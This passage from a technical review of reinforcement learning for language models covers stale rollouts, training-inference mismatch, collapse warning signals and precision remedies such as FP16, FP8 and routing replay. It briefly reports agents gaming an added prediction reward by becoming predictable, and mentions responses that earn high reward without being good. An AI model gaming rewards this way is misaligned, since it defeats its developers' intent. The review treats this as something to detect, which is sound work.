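If M₂ exceeds a threshold, M2PO removes outlying tokens from the update until M₂ falls below it. The recommended threshold is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical log-ratio of 0.2.

Suppose every token has a log-ratio of 0.19, which is a ratio of 1.21. PPO's usual clip at 1.2 would remove the gradient of every token with a positive advantage, but M₂ is only 0.036, so M2PO keeps them all. Now suppose that 990 of 1,000 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.1 and the other ten have a log-ratio of 2. M₂ is then about 0.050, and removing three of those ten tokens brings M₂ below the threshold.

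Zheng, Zhao and Chen tested M2PO on eight benchmarks with six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it matched on-policy training even when the data was at least 256 updates old.

### VCPO lowers the learning rate when few responses dominate

Huang and colleagues blame collapse on variance. They weight each response by the product of its token ratios, capped at 8, and find that a few responses come to dominate the update as staleness grows. Their method, VCPO, measures this with the effective sample size:

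ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 63 of 64 responses have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 8, the effective sample size is about 3.2, or 5% of the batch. Small batches give noisier gradients and usually need a lower learning rate. A common rule for optimizers like AdamW is to scale the rate with the square root of the batch size, and VCPO applies it to the effective size:

η_eff = η √(ρ_off/ρ_on)

Here ρ_off is the current effective fraction of the batch and ρ_on is the same fraction measured in on-policy training. If ρ_on is 1, the example batch gets about 22% of the normal learning rate. In the tool-use runs ρ_on was 0.55, because the weights can be uneven even without staleness.

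VCPO also replaces the group average with a baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient. This baseline averages the rewards, weighting each response by w²‖g‖², where g is the gradient of its log-probability, so the responses that most influence the update also count most in the baseline. Computing these gradient sizes makes each training step 19% longer. Each component improved stability on its own, and the combination worked best.

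| Task | Maximum staleness | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B remained stable with a maximum staleness of 128. A constant learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the normal rate, made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy than with VCPO. This supports lowering the rate only when the weights become uneven.

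### GAC removes repeated movement in one direction

Xu and colleagues compared the gradients of consecutive updates. The gradients were nearly perpendicular in synchronous training, but with stale rollouts they often pointed along the same line, which would make errors add up across steps.

Gradient alignment control (GAC) measures the cosine similarity between each gradient and the previous one. It leaves the update unchanged if the similarity is below a lower threshold, shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one if the similarity is between the lower and upper thresholds, and skips the update if the similarity is above the upper threshold. For example, if the cosine is 0.4 and the lower threshold is 0.1, GAC keeps a quarter of that part and all of the rest of the gradient, which reduces the cosine to about 0.11.

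The tests used a staleness of 16 and averaged accuracy over seven math benchmarks.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Stale GRPO | Stale, M2PO | Stale, GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

GAC also kept training stable at a staleness of 32, where ordinary GRPO collapsed. In runs close to the stability limit, Song and colleagues saw the cosine rise only shortly before collapse, so GAC may have less time to work.

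### Conflicting results for M2PO

M2PO matched on-policy training in the paper that introduced it, but not in tests by three later teams. Xu and colleagues found it less than three points better than uncorrected GRPO and two to five points worse than synchronous training. Li, Ling and colleagues found a larger benefit in their tool-use runs, where M2PO raised accuracy from 29.2% to 39.1%, still six points below synchronous training.

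The worst result came from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school math with a maximum staleness of 12. The share of tokens that M2PO kept became erratic, sometimes falling almost to zero, and training collapsed. Reducing the maximum to 10 didn't reliably help. The original paper used 256 updates, but Huang's team doubts that the two settings are equivalent. The original experiments appear to have used rollouts of one fixed age, while the team's system mixed rollouts of different ages and changed the weights partway through some responses, which could spread the ratios more widely.

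This test also used A6000 GPUs, chosen because that generation can have a larger numerical discrepancy, so the failure doesn't show how much staleness alone M2PO can tolerate.

All three teams tested M2PO as a competitor to their own method, and a threshold that suits one setup may be wrong for another. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which also proposes a competing method, calls M2PO a strong baseline, and its method beats M2PO by only 1.4 points in the more off-policy test. The evidence suggests that M2PO often helps, but that its tolerance of 256 updates doesn't hold generally. The papers on VCPO and GAC don't test each other's methods, so they don't show which is better.

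VCPO and GAC also disagree about the cause of collapse, which VCPO attributes to noise and GAC to a steady bias. Both explanations could be correct for their own runs, because VCPO's whole-response weights are prone to high variance, while GRPO's token-level weights are prone to bias. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) locates the failure in the later tokens of responses with negative advantages and filters the update there.

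### Why a limit in updates doesn't transfer

A claim that a method tolerates a certain number of updates can't be compared directly with another, partly because the numbers measure different things.

| Study | What the number means | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | updates between synchronizations | 8 to 32 |
| Xu and colleagues | age of the rollout policy | 4 to 32 |
| Huang and colleagues | maximum age, with a mixture of ages | 2 to 128 |
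| *Prosperity before Collapse* | minimum age | up to 256 |

An interval of 32 gives an average staleness of 15.5, so it is closer to a constant age of 16 than to a constant age of 32.

Collapse also depends on the size of each update. An interval of 32 led to collapse at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but not at 8 × 10⁻⁸. Batch size matters too, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient. Huang and colleagues used 64 responses per update in one experiment and 2,048 in another. The product of interval and learning rate, S × η, isn't a universal measure either. Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and used rollouts up to eight updates old. They report slower early learning over the first 400 steps, whereas the Llama models with an interval of 8 collapsed after 32 steps.

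Song and colleagues therefore recommend finding the limit separately for each model and training setup. A developer would try a few combinations of interval and learning rate, see which ones collapse, and choose a stable one. If the interval later has to increase, the learning rate should fall roughly in proportion. The developer still needs to test the chosen combination over the full planned number of updates, because a run that fails slowly can look stable in a shorter test.

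Most systems would gain little from allowing staleness in the hundreds. Huang and colleagues found no further speedup beyond a maximum staleness of 10, and Xu and colleagues estimate that most systems stop benefiting at about 16.

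## Which measurements warn of collapse?

The reward is a poor warning of collapse, because it can keep improving in an unstable run until shortly before the run fails. Developers therefore log other quantities as well. Those that compare log q with log p_θ take almost no extra computation, since both are already available. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a documentation page for the Swift training library, describes an option that logs them without changing the loss. Separating policy lag from numerical discrepancy requires an extra forward pass.

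### Token gaps and KL estimates

The simplest measurement is the size of the gap between log p_θ and log q, reported as a mean or a maximum. The mean can hide a few very large gaps, and the maximum depends on a single token. Dong and colleagues used the standard deviation of the ratio p_old/q, which gives large errors more weight than a mean does but still includes every token. They also tracked the Pearson correlation between the two programs' probabilities. This is less sensitive to rare tokens, since a change from 0.002 to 0.001 halves a probability but barely affects the correlation.

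KL estimators summarize the gap as a divergence. With r = p_θ/q for a sampled token, the two common ones are

k1 = −log r

k3 = r − 1 − log r

Suppose a batch has two tokens with log-ratios of +0.4 and −0.4. Their k1 values are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero. Their k3 values are 0.092 and 0.070, which average to about 0.08. An average k1 near zero can therefore mean either that the programs agree or that their differences cancel.

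The estimators k1 and k3 differ by r − 1, which averages to zero when the tokens come from q, so over enough tokens both approach the KL divergence of q from p_θ. k3 is never negative and is usually steadier when the ratios are close to 1, but a single token can dominate it. For example, a token with a log-ratio of +5 adds 142 to the k3 sum but subtracts only 5 from the k1 sum.

This reasoning fails if the trainer puts p_old in the denominator while the tokens come from q. The average of r − 1 is then generally not zero, and neither estimator measures a true divergence. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the VeXact study, computed both estimates this way, and both missed the early decline. k1 was even lower than in the matched run, which the team attributes to cancellation.

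Some logs include the gap in log-perplexity, which is the gap in token log-probability averaged over each response. *Beyond Precision* instead sums the token gaps over each response, takes the absolute value of each sum and averages over the batch. Token gaps of opposite sign can still cancel within a response, but not between responses.

### Uneven importance weights

The second moment is the mean of the squared importance ratio, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1. As the ratios become more uneven, the second moment rises and the effective sample size falls.

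Four responses with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an effective sample size of (1 + 1 + 1 + 5)² / (1² + 1² + 1² + 5²) = 64/28 ≈ 2.29 responses, or 57% of the batch. According to Huang and colleagues, if the weights and gradients are only weakly correlated, the weighted gradient is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 2.29 responses.

Li and colleagues use a shorter formula, 1 divided by the mean of the squared weights, which assumes that the mean weight is 1. In this small batch the mean is 2, so the shorter formula gives 14% instead of 57%. Two systems can log different numbers under the same name for the same batch.

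Effective sample size measures only how uneven the weights are. If four responses each have a weight of 0.2, it is 100%, even though the trainer now assigns each response one fifth of the probability the engine did. Logging the mean weight as well, as Swift does, reveals this shift.

The effective sample size also depends on whether the weights belong to tokens or to whole responses. Suppose the chi-squared divergence is 0.001 per token and the ratios are independent. The effective sample size over tokens is then 99.9%. For responses of 4,000 tokens, the mean squared weight is 1.001⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 55, so the effective sample size over responses is below 2%. Li and Liu derived this exponential growth. Swift's chi-squared figure for responses doesn't show the growth because it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. That keeps the figure on the same scale as the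 token figure, but a low value is of little use for judging a method that weights responses by the full product.

Logging the share of tokens or responses that a method clips or masks takes no extra computation, but the share can't be compared across methods. In Dong and colleagues' run with the strongest token-level clipping, the share rose from 0.24% at update 4 to 0.35% at update 400, and the discrepancy grew abnormally. With a method that clips whole responses, the share fell from 15% at first to 8.5% at update 400, and the discrepancy didn't grow abnormally. If the ratio is p_θ/p_old, the share is also zero on the first update after sampling, however large the numerical discrepancy is.

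### Signals from the optimizer and the responses

Training code usually computes the gradient norm already, to limit the size of each update. The norm reflects both the useful gradient and noise, so a change in it doesn't identify a cause. It exploded when training collapsed in the failed runs of Liu and colleagues, and it spiked briefly just before the collapse in a tool-use run by Huang and colleagues. But in the VeXact team's GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, the reward began to fall long before the norm spiked, so a steady norm is weak evidence that a run is healthy.

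The cosine between successive gradients, which GAC uses to control updates, requires storing the previous gradient, which is as large as the model. Song and colleagues show that, when the mean gradient changes slowly, the cosine is roughly

SNR / (1 + SNR)

where SNR is the squared size of the mean gradient divided by the variance of its noise. If the noise variance is nine times the squared mean, the cosine is 0.1.

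Stable runs also had a high cosine early on, while their rewards were rising quickly, so a high cosine doesn't necessarily warn of collapse. A run with a low cosine may still be unstable. AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight, so weights with small gradients can drift steadily while contributing little to the cosine. Near the stability limit, the cosine rose only shortly before collapse.

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is: −Σ p log p, averaged over positions. It is 0.69 nats for an even choice between two tokens and close to zero when one token is nearly certain. The trainer can compute it from the logits it already has. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, treats a steady fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign that the model is settling on a few outputs. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, entropy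 fell in some unstable runs and surged in others, so an alarm for low entropy alone would miss some failures.

The guide also recommends monitoring the standard deviation of rewards, since GRPO learns nothing from groups with identical rewards. The standard deviation is zero both when the model always fails and when it always succeeds, and the mean reward distinguishes the two cases. For agents that use tools, the guide also recommends tracking the share of outputs that the software cannot parse.

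Response length is easy to log, and a sudden increase triggers the learning-rate schedule in *Beyond Precision*. But longer responses can also indicate better reasoning, and failing models don't all become verbose. Among Li and colleagues' collapsed runs, two produced answers of about 26 tokens and one produced responses that reached the length limit.

The update-direction test that the VeXact team used is more direct. It checks whether the update moved each token's probability in the direction of its advantage, which takes one extra forward pass for each batch tested.

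But a simple count of reversals can mislead. If the log-probabilities of three tokens with an advantage of 1 change by +0.1, +0.1 and −0.0001 nats, a third of the tokens moved the wrong way, but the wrong movement is only 0.05% of the total. Weighting each change by its size avoids this problem. Scoring the tokens in the inference engine too, after it receives the new weights, would show whether the improvement also appears in the engine's probabilities.

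### Prefixes the engine rarely reaches

All the measurements that compare p_θ with q use responses sampled from the engine. If the engine has old weights, the trainer may have shifted toward responses that the engine almost never produces, and a KL estimate on the engine's prefixes can stay small despite this shift.

Suppose a response begins with either A or B. The engine samples A with probability 0.999, but the trainer now assigns 0.5 to each. After A, the two assign identical probabilities for another 1,000 tokens. A response that begins with A has a gap of 0.69 nats at its first token and none afterward, which averages about 0.0007 nats per token, as small as the ordinary discrepancy between two bf16 programs. In a batch of 512 responses, there is a 60% chance that none begins with B. The log then contains no information about what follows B, even though half of the trainer's own responses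 would begin with it.

Li and colleagues observed this kind of failure in Qwen3-1.7B. Two of three runs with a stale engine fell below the initial model's accuracy, while their next-token KL on the engine's prefixes stayed within the range of runs that were still learning. The team then sampled 256 responses from each trained model and measured their KL divergence from the initial model, which the engine was using. Tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001 contributed about 90% of this divergence at the two collapses and at most 14% before them.

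The measurement exposes the blind spot, but it jumped at the same time as the collapse, so it may confirm a failure without giving much warning. Across checkpoints, its rank correlation with accuracy loss was 0.80, only slightly higher than the 0.74 for a KL measured on fixed prefixes against an on-policy run. It also requires generating new responses with the trainer's weights. The blind spot matters less in a synchronous system, because the next batch comes from the updated model and includes the new prefixes.

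### How much warning do they give?

Published lead times are hard to compare because some studies measure back from a fall in reward, while others report only which curve moved first.

In Dong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts experiments, the spread of p_old/q rose noticeably before entropy or the gradient norm looked abnormal. Their clearest example is a run in which they deliberately distorted the token weights to increase the discrepancy, which may favor that measurement. *Beyond Precision* found no such early warning in a dense 4B model, where the whole-response gap rose at about the same time as test accuracy collapsed. The difference may be due to the type of model or the choice of measurement, since errors within a response can cancel in the whole-response gap.

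For stale rollouts, the effective sample size has the best support as a warning of collapse. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a maximum staleness of 10, the effective sample size declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence spiked and the reward dropped. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with token-level weights, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, just as the model began to diverge from on-policy training. By step 30, the divergence was 152 times the normal difference between two on-policy runs, so the warning came before most of the damage. The mean lag would have warned later. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed with the same mean, the effective sample size would not have crossed one half until step 14.

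*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tests a warning rule more strictly, by fixing it before applying it to new runs. Its agents received an added reward for accurate predictions, which led some of them to become predictable instead of solving their tasks. The rule requires a decline in entropy, a prediction measure of at least 0.95 and a length of at least 95% of a set horizon. The thresholds came from four collapsed runs. In three other collapsed runs, the rule gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

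Three successes are weak evidence, since a rule that catches only half of all collapses would catch three in a row one time in eight. These collapses were also caused by the reward rather than the sampling mismatch, so the thresholds may not transfer to collapses caused by the mismatch. *What Broke & Why* gives the usual warning time as 30 to 100 steps before collapse and advises choosing thresholds before a run starts. That advice is sound even if the range is too optimistic, because a threshold chosen after a collapse can be made to fit that collapse.

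| Measurement | Source detected | Known failure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean token gap | whole mismatch | hides rare large gaps | no separate test |
| maximum token gap | whole mismatch | rises with the number of tokens | no separate test |
| spread of p_old/q | numerical discrepancy | hardly moved in a dense model | before entropy and gradient norm in Dong and colleagues' runs |
| k1 | whole mismatch, with q in the denominator | errors cancel | flat during early decline if p_old replaces q |
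| k3 | whole mismatch, with q in the denominator | one token can dominate | flat during early decline if p_old replaces q |
| second moment, effective sample size | uneven weights, especially from lag | overlooks a uniform shift; token figures hide growth over a response | before the KL spike in Huang and colleagues' run |
| clipped or masked share | ratios outside the chosen range | depends on the method and denominator | no consistent lead |
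| gradient norm | any source | mixes signal and noise | just before collapse, or long after decline begins |
| gradient cosine | repeated movement in one direction | high early in healthy runs | late near the stability limit |
| entropy | change in the policy from any cause | can fall or rise | after the spread of p_old/q in Dong and colleagues' runs |
| response length | change in the policy from any cause | can also rise with better reasoning | about 190 steps before collapse in a 4B model |
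| update direction | updates that fail to follow the advantages | counts tiny reversals | present in the first 10 steps of one run |
| KL share on tokens rare under the old weights | shift to new prefixes | needs fresh responses | at collapse |

### Finding the cause

When an alarm goes off, the developer can separate the possible causes in this order:

1. Replay the same tokens at identical weights. This requires a saved batch with the original token IDs, log q and the version of the weights that generated each token. The trainer loads those weights and scores the tokens. The result, log p_old − log q, contains the numerical discrepancy and any recording errors, but no policy lag.

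2. Look for recording errors. Over many tokens, p_old/q should average about 1. If the engine used top-p sampling and the trainer used the full vocabulary, the average is instead the share of probability that the engine kept, such as 0.9. If the gap shrinks when the trainer loads an earlier checkpoint, the engine was probably using older weights than the log claims. Scoring the batch again in the engine, with other requests alongside it, shows how much the engine's own results vary.

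3. Score the tokens with the current weights. The difference from the replay is the policy lag, and the effective sample size of p_θ/p_old shows how unevenly it affects the batch. In a synchronous run with one update per batch, the lag before the update should be zero.

4. Sample a few hundred responses from the current weights and read some of them. This can reveal a shift to new prefixes, broken formatting or responses that earn a high reward without being good.

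5. Restart from a checkpoint before the trouble and change one thing at a time. Copying the weights to the engine before every update, with one update per batch, removes the lag. Sampling with an engine that matches the trainer removes the discrepancy. A gap in the logs doesn't prove that it caused the collapse, so these restarts are the real test, and they have to run well past the original point of failure to rule out a mere delay.

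If the run still collapses without lag or numerical discrepancy, the likely cause is a faulty reward or an ordinary optimization fault, such as an excessive learning rate or a bug in the loss. Lowering the learning rate is the last test because it can also suppress the effects of lag and numerical discrepancy, so a successful run at a lower rate doesn't identify the cause.

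## Can the gap be removed at its source?

A developer can remove the numerical discrepancy completely by making the rollout engine and the trainer do the same arithmetic in the same order. This slows down sampling, which already takes most of the training time. Remedies that slow sampling less target one cause, such as coarse rounding, different expert choices or quantized rollouts. None of these methods removes policy lag. Addressing that requires copying weights more often or limiting staleness.

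### Finer rounding with FP16

bf16 and FP16 divide their 16 bits differently. The exponent bits set a number's scale, and the mantissa bits hold its digits.

| | bf16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 |
| Mantissa bits | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 |
| Smallest positive number at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

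The sum of 256, 1 and 1 can come out as 256 or 258 in bf16, but it is always 258 in FP16, where numbers of that size are 0.25 apart. FP16 still rounds, in steps one eighth as large as those of bf16.

The drawback of FP16 is that its range is smaller than bf16's. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero in FP16, so its weight doesn't change. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a large factor. With a factor of 65,536, the gradient becomes about 0.00066, which FP16 can store, and the trainer divides the gradient by the same factor before it updates the weights. If a scaled gradient exceeds the largest FP16 number, the software lowers the factor. The GPUs have to synchronize the factor at every step, which is one reason developers moved to bf16.

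Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that bf16's wide range matters less after pre-training, when the typical size of the weights and activations is already settled. They sampled responses from a 1.5B reasoning model and recomputed their probabilities in the trainer. The gap, measured over whole responses, was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with bf16. The model's accuracy was about the same in both formats, so any benefit from FP16 during training is unlikely to come from better rollouts.

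The training test used 1,460 math problems that the initial model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100% on them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 in both the inference engine and the trainer, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%. Other algorithms did almost as well in FP16, which suggests that much of the difference between them in BF16 came from how they handled the mismatch.

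The benefit also appeared in other models. A 3B Llama-based model became unstable after about 150 steps in bf16 but not in FP16, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained more stably in FP16 with each of three algorithms.

Qi and colleagues also tried a bf16 trainer with a 32-bit (FP32) engine. Training was stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. Because the trainer still rounded to bf16, this run succeeded without eliminating the gap.

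"Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16" calls BF16 the root cause of the mismatch, but BF16 can work if the rollout engine and the trainer round in the same way. Ke and colleagues prevented collapse in BF16 by changing only where the trainer rounds. FP16 is better understood as reducing the harm from the remaining differences between the two programs.

FP16 doesn't always prevent training problems. The 4B model in *Beyond Precision* collapsed in FP16 too. In *QaRL*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got invalid gradients when they stored the trainer's weights in FP16 with loss scaling, but not when they used BF16. Qi and colleagues saw occasional numerical spikes in one framework and expect that very large models may need extra work to prevent overflow.

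### A more precise output layer

A narrower option is to use FP32 only for the output layer, which produces the logits. MiniMax did this in 2025 for its reasoning model MiniMax-M1. In bf16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a logit of about 20 by up to 0.0625, enough to change the token's odds by about 6%.

FP32 removes this last rounding error but not the errors from earlier layers. Yao and colleagues made the same change to vLLM and still found a large gap, and Qi and colleagues think the change is not enough to prevent collapse.

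### A fixed order of addition

In 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published batch-invariant kernels, the kind that VeXact uses. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* how these kernels keep the order of addition fixed. Each GPU core adds up all the terms for its own part of the output, instead of splitting a long sum with other cores.

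The engine's results then no longer depend on the batch, but they can still differ from the trainer's. One reason is tensor parallelism, in which the engine splits individual matrices among GPUs. For some matrices, each GPU computes separate outputs, so the split doesn't affect any sum. For others, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add the parts together. An FSDP trainer instead computes each sum on one GPU.

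Suppose a sum has eight terms, a to h. One GPU might add them in sequence, starting with ((a + b) + c) + d. If four GPUs hold two terms each, they first compute a + b, c + d, e + f and g + h. The tree-based kernels that Zhang and colleagues developed always use the second kind of order:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

A single GPU computes the whole tree. With two GPUs, each computes half, and with four, each computes one pair. The remaining additions take place between GPUs, but the order of additions stays the same.

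Qwen3-8B answered AIME 2024 problems under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, with fixed random seeds. It produced 12 different outputs per problem with ordinary kernels, an average of 7.9 with batch-invariant kernels, and one with both batch-invariant and tree-based kernels.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on GSM-8K, with vLLM running on four GPUs. When the engine and trainer both used both kinds of kernel, the KL divergence between them was exactly zero. Accuracy reached 73%, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. The experiment used only one small model and easy problems, and the new kernels also changed the trainer's arithmetic. But the result agrees with the larger experiments that used VeXact to diagnose collapse.

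These kernels slow generation. On four H20 GPUs, batch-invariant kernels increased Qwen3-8B's generation time by 10% to 33%, and both kinds together by 22% to 63%. If sampling takes 70% of a training step, using both kinds makes the whole step about 15% to 44% longer, before counting any slowdown in the trainer.

The developers of vLLM and of TorchTitan, a training library, have also built a system in which the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical results. Gu and colleagues decided against this approach because they estimated that the necessary kernels cause an average slowdown of about a factor of two, much larger than the slowdown Zhang and colleagues measured.

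Some of the lost speed may be recoverable, since Zhang and colleagues describe their kernel as a demonstration that is not yet fully tuned. Its tree-based matrix multiplication reached 63% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library, on large batches in bf16, and was about as fast as cuBLAS in FP32. They have not yet extended the kernel to quantized models. Matching kernels may also not be enough when a developer samples on one type of GPU and trains on another, because different types can use different instructions for matrix multiplication.

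### Replaying the engine's expert choices

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the engine and the trainer send the same token to different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 math problems in the SGLang engine, then ran the same tokens through a Megatron trainer. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two systems. Because each token passes through many routers, 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

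Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the engine chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes its own router scores and uses them to weight the experts' outputs. Suppose the trainer scores experts A, B and C at 1.0, 0.301 and 0.300, and each token uses two experts. The trainer alone would choose A and B. If the engine chose A and C, replay makes the trainer use those two, with weights of

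e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.67 for A and 0.33 for C.

The router can still learn because its scores affect these weights.

Routing replay halved the estimated KL divergence per token from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for the dense model Qwen3-8B. It also made large disagreements between the two programs about ten times rarer. This suggests that routing causes most of the extra discrepancy in the mixture-of-experts model.

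The table gives the best accuracy in each run.

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, math, 8 updates per batch | 48.8%, collapse at step 120 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, math, 1 update per batch | 62.2%, collapse at step 60 | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, math, 1 update per batch | 61.7%, collapse at step 105 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 31.8%, collapse at step 90 | 38.6% |
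| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned, math | 23.6%, collapse at step 100 | 26.4% |

None of the runs with replay collapsed. In the run that failed at step 60, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens. With replay, this share stayed below 0.01%.

But the main math runs lasted only 180 steps. In the VeXact study, a closely related model with an ordinary engine didn't begin to decline until step 280, so 180 stable steps can't rule out a slower failure. The large accuracy differences are more convincing, since they appeared within the same number of steps.

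Replay made training only 3.45% slower and used a few extra gigabytes of ordinary memory on each machine. The engine can also store the expert choices alongside its cached attention results, which avoids recomputing them for each turn of a conversation with tools.

Zheng and colleagues compare rollout routing replay with an earlier method, vanilla routing replay, which records the experts the trainer chooses at the sampling weights and reuses those choices during later updates. Vanilla routing replay prevents weight updates from changing which experts are chosen but doesn't correct for differences between the sampling and training programs, so it has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch. Rollout routing replay addresses both problems.

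Fixing the experts can hide part of the policy lag, though. After several updates, the model might choose different experts for the same response, but the trainer would still compute probabilities with the old choices. Its p_θ would then differ from the policy that the engine will run next.

### The same low precision on both sides

Quantizing the trainer's forward pass as well can narrow the gap that quantized rollouts create. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base the effects of quantizing only the rollouts and quantizing both, with truncated importance weights in every run.

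When only the engine used FP8, the KL divergence grew throughout training and jumped above 5 around step 700, as accuracy and response length dropped. When both programs used FP8, accuracy followed the bf16 run and reached roughly 55% to 60% on AIME 2024. The KL divergence was still higher than with bf16, in part because the two programs still used different kernels. In another experiment with a smaller batch, training with FP8 in the engine alone also kept pace with bf16.

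Quantizing the trainer can create new problems. FP8 has two versions, one with finer steps and a maximum of 448, and one with coarser steps and a maximum of 57,344. The runs that succeeded used the finer version in the forward pass and the coarser one for gradients. When Qiu and colleagues used the finer version for both, training collapsed after about 500 steps because too many gradients in the expert layers exceeded 448. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also finds that matching the precision narrows the gap but leaves other sources of instability.

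Running the router at higher precision than FP8 also helped. With an FP8 router, the KL divergence was about 0.004 early in training, the highest of the settings tested. A bf16 router reduced it, and an FP32 router brought little further benefit.

FP8 made sampling 30% to 50% faster for the 30B model and 10% to 20% faster for an 8B dense model. It did not noticeably speed up the trainer, so its main benefit there was the smaller mismatch.

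QaRL goes further and stores the weights in 4 bits. The trainer keeps a bf16 copy of the weights, but in each forward pass it rounds them to 4 bits and uses the same kind of low-bit arithmetic as the engine. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so the trainer computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. It then updates the bf16 copy, where small changes can add up until they change a 4-bit value.

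| Model | bf16 in both | 4-bit engine only | QaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.5% | 29.3% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8% | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 52.1% | 45.7% | 51.2% |

These averages over math benchmarks don't isolate the effect of matching the precision. QaRL also changes the training objective to drop whole responses from the update when their importance ratios fall outside set limits. In a separate test, training collapsed with a standard objective that computes ratios over whole responses, even though the precision matched.

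Gu and colleagues attribute the collapse to repetitive, garbled text that quantized models sometimes produce in long responses. Matching the trainer to the engine doesn't stop the engine from generating such text. Training the 30B model was 1.3 times as fast with QaRL as with bf16, and 1.4 times as fast when only the engine was quantized.

### Why 4-bit activations are harder to match

*QUADS* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also quantized the activations, the intermediate results a model computes for each token. Its 4-bit format can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale that 16 neighboring numbers share. With a bf16 trainer, training collapsed after about 150 steps. Quantizing weights and activations separately showed that the activations caused most of the gap. Rounding the weights in the trainer as well reduced the weight error, but doing the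 same for activations did not help.

Both programs start with identical weights, so rounding them by the same rule gives identical results. But each program computes its own activations, which already differ slightly before rounding. Suppose the engine computes 1.26 and the trainer computes 1.24. The nearest 4-bit values are 1.5 and 1.0, so rounding turns a difference of 0.02 into one of 0.5.

This also explains why FP8 activations are easier to match. Near 1.25, the finer FP8 format has steps of 0.125, so the same kind of error is a quarter as large.

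In the trainer, QUADS therefore rounds only the weights. In the engine, it applies a second 4-bit calculation to the activation channels with the largest errors. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 72.9%, compared with 73.2% for bf16 and 51.4% for the uncorrected 4-bit run. Sampling was 16% faster than with FP8. Rounding the weights in the trainer was enough to prevent collapse, but without the second calculation the model learned more slowly than with bf16.

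### Which causes remain

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains besides policy lag | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | most rounding differences | smaller rounding differences | loss scaling and a risk of overflow |
| FP32 output layer | rounding of the logits | errors from earlier layers | slower arithmetic in one layer |
| Batch-invariant kernels | changes with batch size | differences between kernels and GPU layouts | 10–33% longer generation |
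| Batch-invariant and tree-based kernels in both programs | the whole numerical discrepancy | none in the tested setup | 22–63% longer generation |
| Rollout routing replay | different expert choices | rounding within the chosen experts | 3.45% longer training |
| FP8 in both programs | much of the quantization gap | kernel differences | risk of gradient overflow |
| 4-bit weights in both programs | the weights' quantization error | activation and kernel differences | part of the speedup |

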